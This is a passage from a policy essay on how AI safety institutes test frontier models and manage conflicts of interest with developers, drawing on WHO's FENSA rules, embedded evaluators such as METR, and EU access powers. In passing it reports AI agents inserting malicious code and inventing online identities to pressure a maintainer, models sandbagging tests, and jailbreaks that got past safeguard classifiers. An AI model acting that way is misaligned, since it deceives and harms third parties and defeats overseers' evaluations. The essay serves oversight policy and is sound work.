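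When a public model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, testers need a version without safeguards to find out whether it could. Anyone who steals the model or finds a new jailbreak can use whatever abilities the safeguards blocked. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied such versions in 2025. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes Anthropic's versions as ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones.

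This kind of testing has its own dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for hacking skills with some safety filters off and the open internet available, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. After tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, it was able to resume most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

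Even an unprotected model can mislead a tester by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers who see only the answers can't tell deliberate failure from a real lack of ability. The model's written reasoning, or measurements of its internal activity, might show that it recognised the test and chose to fail. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to.

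Developers' public accounts show only partial access at this level. OpenAI let the British testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors, the models that watch for misuse. Anthropic gave testers live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen questions and answers for harmful content. Neither company mentioned handing over the files that make up a model.

The deepest access is to the company itself, including its own test results and its engineers. Some risks lie in how a developer uses a model, and even a tester with a perfect copy of that model would miss them. For example, a developer may rely on an internal monitor to catch an AI agent that sabotages its work. Someone has to attack the monitor to learn whether it works. The UK's AI Security Institute has started doing this at frontier companies, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

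Internal documents also save time. Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests its policy prohibits, so they knew where to look.

### What partnership has produced

The UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025). DSIT (2026) repeated the figure in its annual report, but DSIT is the institute's parent department, so its report is not independent confirmation. Beaumont did not list the models or separate those tested before release from those tested afterwards. The US institute's count of more than 40 evaluations has the same gap. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these totals how many models either institute tested early enough to affect a launch.

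The evidence for the repairs is better, because the institutes and the companies agree that they happened. OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. From May 2025 it also worked with the UK institute on safeguards against biological misuse. The British testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again, while the two sides met about once a week. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its classifiers.

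Anthropic reported that government testers could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw it then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard system in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

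All these details come from the two companies. NIST confirmed the improvements only in general terms, and the UK AI Security Institute added in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that non-public tools and details of the safeguards had helped its testers. Even the UK testers' conclusion that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI.

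It is also hard to know what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and some of those testers might have found the same flaws. The British team also had help that criminals would not have. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and acknowledged that attackers without such help would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. A count of flaws found this way may overstate the danger to the public. Supporters of partnerships can fairly reply that testers have only weeks to look for weaknesses that criminals can spend years looking for, and that inside information makes up for the shorter time.

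Published evaluations are the easiest results for outsiders to examine. The two institutes have jointly published their 2024 pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, they published joint tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The UK institute also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so other researchers can run similar tests on released models. But they need the developer's permission to repeat a test that used a version without safeguards.

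The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. This shows that much stronger safeguards are possible. But the summary of the findings does not name the models or credit the difference to government testing, and a developer might have built the stronger safeguards without it.

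### Skill and shared interest

Supporters also argue that an institute cut off from developers would soon lose its ability to test well, because methods go out of date quickly. In 2026 the UK institute showed that standard tests of AI agents cap the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. A tester who has recently worked at a developer, or who talks to its engineers every week, is more likely to notice such problems early.

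DSIT's research budget for the four years to 2030 includes £240 million for the institute, but the institute still pays less than the companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised it for attracting top technical people into government anyway. Working on unreleased models is presumably part of the attraction, and a strict firewall would end that work.

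Long relationships may also improve the tests. Anthropic wrote that single evaluations have value, but that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. The CEPA article, whose author held a Google policy fellowship at the centre, said that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading labs had helped the UK institute build trust with companies. People who worry about cultural capture could cite the same hiring as evidence for their concern.

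Developers and governments both want to find serious flaws in AI models. A developer could lose customers and face lawsuits and much harsher laws if its model helped someone attack a hospital or make a biological weapon. Governments can help developers find these flaws because they have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

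This argument is strong for flaws that a company can fix easily. Fixing ChatGPT Agent took a day's work, and OpenAI had every reason to do it. If testers instead found a danger that would take six months to fix while a rival was about to launch, the company would bear all the losses from a delay, but much of the harm from a disaster would fall on the public. The public examples from 2025 mostly involve safeguard weaknesses that developers could repair, so they don't show how a developer behaves when an institute's finding threatens a launch.

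### Private repairs and public reassurance

Fixing flaws privately makes a product safer, but customers and voters learn little about how unsafe it was or whether serious flaws remain. OpenAI didn't rate the severity of the dozen or more reports on its biological safeguards, and it didn't claim to have resolved them all before launch. The CEPA article, however, described more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5, "all of which were fixed before release". That description needn't have been meant to mislead, since people who hear that a government tested a product may assume that it passed.

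Companies benefit from that assumption. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the institutes, and wrote that such close partnerships strengthen confidence in its systems' security. Ministers benefit too, since they want public services to use AI. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that the institute was helping companies fix vulnerabilities before wide use, and presented safe AI as a way to make those services more efficient. The Federation of American Scientists has warned against accepting AI's outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and trusting a government test with unpublished results requires the same kind of faith.

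One reply from supporters of close partnerships is that the institute does not certify models, and that its best-known finding does little to promote any developer, because its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

Another is that it has become more willing to name models. The business publication Raconteur reported that, at one point after the institute changed its name in 2025, it had published performance tests of only two models. By late October 2026, six of its blog posts named a model in the title. One, from 28 September, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute published the post days after news broke that OpenAI might withhold its next models. This is good evidence that the institute doesn't always soften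 its findings to protect its access, though one case can't settle the matter.

Supporters also point out that a full public account of a jailbreak would teach criminals how to use it. This is a good reason to keep the method secret, at least until the company has fixed the flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall results, since an institute could publish how many serious flaws it found and how many remained at launch without describing any of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended something close to this under the motto "trust but verify". It advised policymakers to draw on industry's expertise, but also to require companies to publish information and to have independent ways of checking the companies' safety claims.

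Developers might respond to such publicity by offering less access, which a voluntary system allows. In September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had released a model without British testing for the first time. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute's work, concluded that it could no longer take privileged access for granted. Narayan's emphasis also changed. Seven months after telling Parliament that the institute needed no reform to improve its access, the minister argued that testing was not enough and that countries must strengthen their own defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan,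 2026).

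## The case for contact under strict rules, as at the World Health Organization

A safety institute could keep testing a developer's unreleased models while refusing its money, loaned staff and edits to the final report. People who take this middle position think a firewall gives up too much, but that close partnership relies too heavily on trust. They would write a separate rule for each way a company can influence a public body, and apply the strictest rules to the work where influence would do the most harm.

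The World Health Organization has tried contact under strict rules for ten years. It can't treat every company as it treats tobacco companies, because it needs drug makers to develop and supply medicines. In May 2016 its member states adopted the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (FENSA), which governs WHO's dealings with everyone who isn't a government.

### How WHO decides whom to work with

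FENSA covers four kinds of outside body: companies, nongovernmental organisations, philanthropic foundations and universities. A trade association counts as a company, and so can a patients' charity if a drug maker finances it and steers its decisions. It sorts engagement into five types: attending meetings, giving money or goods, supplying evidence, campaigning, and collaborating on technical work such as product development.

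Suppose a WHO team wants to work with a maker of blood-pressure monitors. The team first considers whether the project would serve public health, looks the company up in WHO's register, and writes down the benefits and risks it expects. A specialist unit then does due diligence on the company, including who owns and funds it, its record on health and labour, and what it hopes to get from WHO. The unit also assesses the project's risks, such as that the company might use it to improve its image, gain an edge over competitors or influence a standard for monitors. WHO should go ahead only if the benefits outweigh the remaining risks and the cost of managing them.

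The specialist unit only makes a recommendation, though. The team that wants the project usually decides, which is a weakness in the design because that team has the most to lose from a refusal. For low-risk work, the team can do a simplified check itself.

An organisation that works with WHO must disclose its governance, assets, income and sources of funding. WHO publishes a summary of this information in a public register, along with a description of the joint work. Member governments can also read the due diligence reports. If an organisation misuses WHO's name or tries to exert undue influence, WHO can respond with anything from a reminder to ending the relationship.

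WHO refuses to engage with the tobacco and arms industries, or with groups that promote the tobacco industry's interests. Its staff must exercise "particular caution" with other companies whose products or policies harm health.

### Limits on money, staff and standards

WHO does not take staff on loan from companies. It can borrow experts from charities, foundations and universities, but the World Health Assembly asked for criteria that would keep them out of managerial and sensitive posts and limit their stay to two years.

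WHO does not let companies pay for its "normative work", broadly the setting of policies, norms and standards. Companies can submit evidence on a proposed standard, but WHO must analyse that evidence independently, and companies have no part in the decision. For other work, a company generally can't fund a project when the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. No programme may rely on company money to continue, and donors may not mention their gifts in advertising.

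WHO's exception for clinical trials is the closest parallel to the testing of AI models. A company may help pay for a WHO trial of its own product if the research matters to public health and needs WHO's involvement. WHO must control how the trial runs and what it publishes about the results. The public terms of the American and British agreements with AI developers don't settle who controls publication. WHO may also charge companies the cost of evaluating their products against its guidelines, on the understanding that an evaluation is not an endorsement.

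Under rules like these, the UK's AI Security Institute could probably continue its research with Google DeepMind on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because FENSA encourages technical collaboration. Joint research on measuring a model's risks, which the 2024 American agreements provide for, would be harder to justify. FENSA counts gathering information as part of setting a standard, so an institute that wanted to turn such research into a standard test would have to take the developer's data as evidence and do the analysis itself. The institute could hire former OpenAI employees but not borrow current ones. The rules would not cover government purchases of AI products, since FENSA leaves procurement to WHO's financial regulations.

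The comparison with WHO fails because an institute is more dependent on developers. If WHO turns down one company's money, it can look for another donor or do less, but an institute can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer. FENSA-style rules could protect an institute's standards and remove many conflicts of interest, but it would still depend just as much on developers for access.

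### What happened when WHO applied the rules

IP-Watch (2016) reported that delegates unanimously praised FENSA. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, also praised it in its statement *WHA 69, 11.3 Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), calling it an opportunity to give "an equitable voice" to public and private organisations.

Many campaigners objected to that. IBFAN, a network that campaigns against the marketing of baby formula, complained in its *Evaluation of WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA)* (2019) that the term "non-State actors" hides who is working for the public good. Companies and public-interest groups wear the same colour badges at WHO meetings. IBFAN also feared "image transfer", in which a company gains respectability by appearing beside WHO, and blamed governments for leaving WHO so short of money that it needed private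 partners.

The law professor Rodwin (2020), in *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest*, argued that FENSA legitimises companies' participation in making health policy. Rodwin also argued that it departs from the standard legal definition of a conflict of interest, which makes such conflicts harder to recognise and control. Rodwin was especially critical of WHO's related advice on nutrition that governments weigh the benefits of a partnership against its risks. Under that test, a large enough benefit can excuse any conflict of interest. Rodwin preferred a presumption against working with companies that have serious conflicts, with only limited grounds for overcoming it.

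Rodwin's example also weakens the argument that developers and institutes want the same thing. Vitamin makers and governments both want to reduce vitamin deficiency, but the makers want to do it by selling vitamins, while a government should care about the whole diet. Similarly, a developer and an institute may both want to fix a jailbreak, but only the developer has a commercial reason to want the model to go on sale afterwards.

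Even the ban on company money for normative work has a gap. The campaign group Third World Network pointed out that FENSA never defines "normative work", and that negotiators dropped a plan to pool company donations, which would have prevented any single donor from being linked to a project. WHO (2019) acknowledged that it was hard to define how far outsiders could contribute to this work, because it needed their data but had to avoid their undue influence.

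Other critics thought the rules slowed WHO down too much. An official evaluation in 2019 recorded a perception among staff that WHO was "increasingly paralysed due to resolutions, rules, regulations and frameworks", according to the People's Health Movement briefing *19.5 Engagement with NSAs*. The evaluators found that WHO had applied FENSA in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner", with too little money and, at first, too little support from senior managers. Their task was to judge how WHO applied the framework and how this affected its work, so they didn't decide whether the framework itself was sound.

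WHO's consultations with the alcohol industry on a plan to reduce harmful drinking were a closer test. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (Leung and Casswell, 2021) checked two online consultations against FENSA's requirements. Submissions from organisations with known links to the alcohol industry rose from 43 in 2019 to 63 in 2020. WHO asked respondents about alcohol money but not tobacco links. Organisations with tobacco links took part in both rounds, including representatives of AB InBev, a brewer partly owned by the cigarette company Altria.

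WHO also made little information public. Leung and Casswell found no documents showing that WHO had done due diligence on the respondents, and no alcohol company or trade group among the 218 entries in the register. The 2019 evaluation had found that the register listed only organisations with a formal status called "official relations". For a 2021 meeting with the alcohol industry, WHO published an agenda but no minutes or list of participants.

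The two researchers used only public documents and did not interview WHO staff, so they may have missed some internal checks. But a register is supposed to prevent that uncertainty. WHO did start asking about tobacco and arms links in its third consultation, in July 2021. Worries about company influence remain. In January 2026 the NCD Alliance, a coalition of health charities, welcomed progress on FENSA in its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) but expressed concern at the growing number of proposals involving companies.

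WHO's record suggests that written rules do little without staff to apply them. AI safety institutes would have an easier job in one respect, since they deal with only a handful of frontier developers and could check each one thoroughly. The American institute's $10 million budget might still not cover both testing and a serious compliance office.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Bank supervision involves much closer contact. Some government examiners work inside the banks they oversee, where they can read internal documents and question staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this precedent in September 2026 when he proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators similar access.

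Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

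OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

The newsletter writer Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with banks because a bank examiner has the government's authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubted that METR had enough staff or independence. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

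Gyges is right about authority, but an examiner with legal powers could also come to see a bank as its managers do after years of working in the same building. A government that stationed its testers at a developer's offices would need to rotate them, whatever legal powers they had.

METR soon showed that it was willing to criticise Anthropic in public. On 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's assessment of the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the models assessed posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

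The disagreement was partly about wording. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without access to the private version, METR could not have shown how much doubt the public wording left out.

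Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused this.

Readers could check much less of METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So even a company that can't veto an evaluator's conclusions can make them hard for the public to judge.

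Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

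If the evidence describes how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the danger METR was studying. Anthropic's reason is a good argument against publication, but a weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to a few people who answer to the public.

### Independence rules for AI auditors

Several recent proposals would set standards for the people who do this work. The largest, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have auditors examine a whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, and report how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger auditing market, though they also know from experience how developers negotiate.

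Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers. Under Anthropic's own standard, which is stricter on shares, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest even if nobody there owns a share, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would also use standard terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction.

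In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose using a common fund to separate the body that pays from the one that evaluates. They are wary of evaluators who sit inside companies, arguing that developers still control the terms and that evaluation could narrow to what developers find useful.

Legislators have begun to write independence into law, but only in general terms. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any developer to use a designated organisation. An Ohio bill would license organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry.

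The rules should treat advice separately from reporting test results. A tester who tells a developer that a safeguard failed is only reporting a result, but if she then helps design the replacement and later tests it, she is judging her own work. In 2025 the UK institute's testers repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards while the company improved them. Under a strict rule, a fresh team would have made the final assessment. Such a rule would make an institute somewhat less efficient, because the people who know a safeguard best would have to hand over to colleagues who know it less well.

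### A six-week test under these rules

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June and gives it to a government institute on 20 April. The dates and limits here are illustrative. Both sides sign the institute's standard terms, which are public and the same for every developer. The terms name the exact version of the model and require the developer to supply a copy without safeguards.

Twelve testers declare their shares, past jobs, job applications and close personal ties. Three of them stand aside. One left the developer eight months ago and has to wait two years before judging its products, another is married to a shareholder, and the third helped the developer design its current safeguards. The former employee may still explain how the developer's systems work, as long as someone records the conversation, but can't choose tasks or score answers.

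The institute pays its staff and computing costs from public funds. The developer pays for its own engineers and for hosting the model, and offers no free computing power for other research. If the government wants its money back, it charges every developer on a fixed scale and sends the proceeds to the treasury, so the institute's budget doesn't grow when it pleases a company. (Drug regulators who rely on company fees face a version of this problem.)

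For the first four weeks, the institute picks the tests and keeps the questions secret. On 4 May a tester finds a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. She reports it to the developer that day, and the developer changes a safeguard. A week later, a colleague who took no part in discussing the repair tests it and finds that a variant of the jailbreak still works.

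On 18 May the institute sends its draft to the developer, which has five working days to correct factual errors and request redactions in writing. The officials who negotiate AI investment don't see the draft. A senior official outside the test team decides on each request, and the institute records the reasons.

The developer may ask to remove the wording of the jailbreak, details of the model's design and other real trade secrets. It cannot remove the number of serious flaws, how many remained when testing ended, how long the testers had or what they concluded. If a redaction removes evidence for a conclusion, the institute marks the gap and describes the type of evidence removed, much as METR did. A few cleared members of a parliamentary committee can read the full version. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

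On 1 June the institute publishes the report, the testers' declarations and the developer's reply. The public learns that a serious flaw remained when testing ended, but not how to exploit it. The developer may link to the report but can't advertise the test as an endorsement.

The institute could publish all this even if the developer objected, because the developer agreed to the terms in April. But those terms cover only this model. If the developer dislikes the report, it can refuse to give the institute access to its next model.

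## The case for legal powers of access and a separate regulator

People who favour legal powers of access would require developers to give testers their models, and would let a separate regulator act on what the testers find. They think close contact between testers and developers is dangerous mainly because developers can choose whether to grant access. A tester can meet a company's engineers every week and still write a harsh report on their product if the company has to hand over its next model whatever she writes.

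### Why an institute might soften a report

An example with invented numbers shows how access granted as a favour could lead an institute to soften its findings. Suppose an institute has found a serious flaw and must choose between a critical report and a milder one. Counting both public safety and its own reputation, the critical report is worth 10 points more to the institute than the milder one. Access to the developer's future models is worth 50 points. The institute's director thinks there is a 30% chance that publishing the critical report will end that access. The expected loss is 30% of 50, or 15 points, which is more than the 10 points gained, so the institute publishes the milder report.

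Parliament then requires developers to supply their models. The director now puts the chance of losing access at 2%, since the company could still win a court case or leave the country. The expected loss falls to 1 point, so the institute publishes, even though its staff are no braver than before.

The tipping point is a 20% chance, which is 10 divided by 50. If future access were worth 200 points, a 5% chance would make the director hold back. So the more an institute learns from early access, the smaller the risk needed to make it cautious. This is a problem for anyone who defends close partnership on the grounds that testers learn a lot from it. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the calculation depends on the director's own guess about how the company would react.

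A very alarming finding might be worth 100 points, and the institute would publish it even at 30%. On these assumptions, dependence is most likely to stop the institute from publishing middling findings, such as a safeguard that fails more often than the developer claims. But the worst findings may also anger a developer most, in which case the 30% would rise along with the value of publishing.

The example leaves out several things. A developer that cuts off a government tester attracts bad headlines and gives legislators a reason to act, so the real chance may be far below 30%. An institute caught softening a report loses the credibility that makes its reports useful. The example also treats the institute as one person, but a minister who wants the company's investment may weigh the loss differently from the scientist who found the flaw. Finally, it omits cultural capture, which a duty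 of access would not address, since a tester who never thinks to run a test has no report to soften.

### What the Commons committee found

Eleven MPs from three parties addressed the problem in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. A month earlier, they had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), they put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, asked how the companies worked with the UK institute, and then heard from the institute.

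The MPs accepted that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's "invaluable work" possible, and they wanted to protect that cooperation. But they found that a developer can still keep a new model from the institute until after launch or stay silent about an incident, and that nobody has to act if the institute and the company disagree about how safe a model is.

A law on access wouldn't solve that last problem. Suppose the institute concludes that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, while the developer's own tests suggest that it couldn't. A right of access would guarantee that the institute could test the model, but the developer would still decide whether to launch it. The committee therefore listed the lack of legal powers over access as only one of ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements. Other gaps included the lack of independent verification of companies'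 safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

The first gap on the list was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. A regulator can't reasonably stop a model for being too dangerous until someone has set the limit, and the committee thought a government accountable to Parliament should set it. Testers can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that help the public should tolerate.

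Another parliamentary committee had already called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, though for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made both recommendations in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after hearing about sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. It found that many regulators dealt with parts of AI and that nobody coordinated them. A regulator with that whole remit would spend much of its time on employers, police forces and prisons, and might have little left for the few companies that build frontier models.

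Some politicians oppose a single regulator. Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary debates, records a former minister telling the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should apply shared principles to AI and balance them against their duties to promote growth. The former minister also praised the UK institute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, Narayan (2026) responded similarly to an MP's question about compulsory safety assessments, saying that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. That makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because the employer is easy to find and already answers to regulators. It makes much less sense for a model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, because the user is the criminal, who will not comply with regulation.

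### Britain's unfulfilled plans

Britain has come close to imposing such a duty. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangement with a legal code requiring developers to share their test results. Labour won the election that July and promised in the King's Speech to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary commitments binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers.

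Two years later, as the Commons committee noted, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. In the meantime the government had signed its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Supporters of a firewall predict that voluntary deals like these reduce the pressure to legislate. The sequence fits their prediction but doesn't prove it, because ministers also had reason to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration over regulation.

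Ministers have not permanently ruled out a law. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that expertise mattered as much as statutes. The minister's example was the child labour laws of the early nineteenth century, which achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. This is a good argument for funding the institute but an odd one for leaving access voluntary, because the 1833 Act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills without the owner's invitation.

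On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. In the hearing transcript Byrne (2026) posted as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the labs. Byrne asked whether developers would agree to this, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic had just redacted. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly out of conversations with the labs, some of which thought intervention was needed. In the government's own account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they may decline.

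### Powers of access in the European Union and the United States

The European Union has written a duty of access into law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and puts the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

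Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Article 93 then allows it to request changes, or to have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access, or gives misleading answers to a demand for information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

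The Act gives the office a power to investigate but does not make a government test a condition of release, so the office could easily end up examining a model that millions of people already use. A developer's duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The four months since then are too short to learn whether European officials write franker reports than British ones because they don't depend on a developer's goodwill.

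The United States has moved in the other direction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, but it did not require them to hand over a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Executive Order 14409 makes participation in testing voluntary for developers.

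State law doesn't fill the gap. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill that Jackson had contrasted with the voluntary memoranda. A narrower law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but gives no public body a right to test a model before release. Most frontier developers are American companies, so Congress could bind them with an ordinary domestic law. Britain can't, so US policy matters a great deal to British testers.

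### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The quickest way to give testers legal powers would be to make the institute the regulator. Skilled testers are scarce, so a new regulator would have to compete with the institute for them or rely on its findings anyway. A single body could also act on a dangerous result the same day, without first persuading another agency that the result was sound.

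The difficulty is that engineers would say less to testers who could fine their employer. In a meeting like the weekly ones between OpenAI's staff and the British testers in 2025, an engineer might mention that a safety monitor misses half the attacks. If the testers could fine the company for that, its lawyers would soon be sitting in.

A combined body would also have a reason to avoid criticizing its past decisions. If it cleared a model in March and its testers found a serious flaw in June, publishing the flaw would mean admitting that the clearance was a mistake. Separate testers would have no clearance to defend. A regulator also has to manage its relations with industry, and the EU's AI Office is responsible for encouraging AI innovation as well as supervising developers.

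Britain separates the investigation of air accidents from the regulation of airlines. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Investigators can compel people to give evidence, but their purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They can also criticise the regulator if its rules were at fault. An AI institute set up in the same way would have a legal right of access to models and documents but no power to punish developers. A separate regulator would enforce that right and decide whether a model could be launched.

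If the testers and the regulator are separate, someone has to decide what the testers pass on. Engineers will treat the testers as the regulator's spies if they report every remark, but if they report nothing, the regulator may not learn of a flaw until it becomes public. A workable law might require the institute to report its test results and any serious flaw the developer hasn't fixed by a set date, but keep what engineers say during a repair confidential. Developers would no doubt dispute which information had to be reported.

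### Captured regulators and grudging cooperation

A regulator with legal powers may not use them. Critics have long accused drug regulators of serving the companies they oversee, even though those regulators can refuse to approve a medicine. A new AI regulator would hire from the same small pool of experts as the institute, hear from the same lobbyists and answer to ministers who want investment. Companies might even prefer a regulator to the present arrangement, because official approval is more useful in advertising than a voluntary test.

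Supporters of legal powers can reply that a separate tester makes capture easier to see. If the institute publishes a finding and the regulator does nothing, journalists and MPs can ask why. That depends on the institute controlling its own reports, so a law that granted access without protecting publication would lose most of the benefit. Both bodies would also still need the rules on shareholdings and job moves that advocates of strict contact want, because a duty of access removes only one source of company influence over a public body.

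Developers might also cooperate only grudgingly if compelled. In 2025 they gave the testers much more than the models themselves. If Parliament ordered a company to supply a model by a set date, the company's engineers could still keep their concerns to themselves.

For the invented institute, the law's effect depends on how much of the 50 points comes from having the model and how much from the developer's willing help. The law cuts the chance of losing the model to 2%, but a critical report still has a 30% chance of ending the help. If each is worth 25 points, the expected loss is 0.5 points for the model plus 7.5 for the help, or 8 in total, and the institute publishes. If the model is worth only 10 points and the help 40, the expected loss is 0.2 plus 12, or 12.2, and the institute softens its report, as it did before the law.

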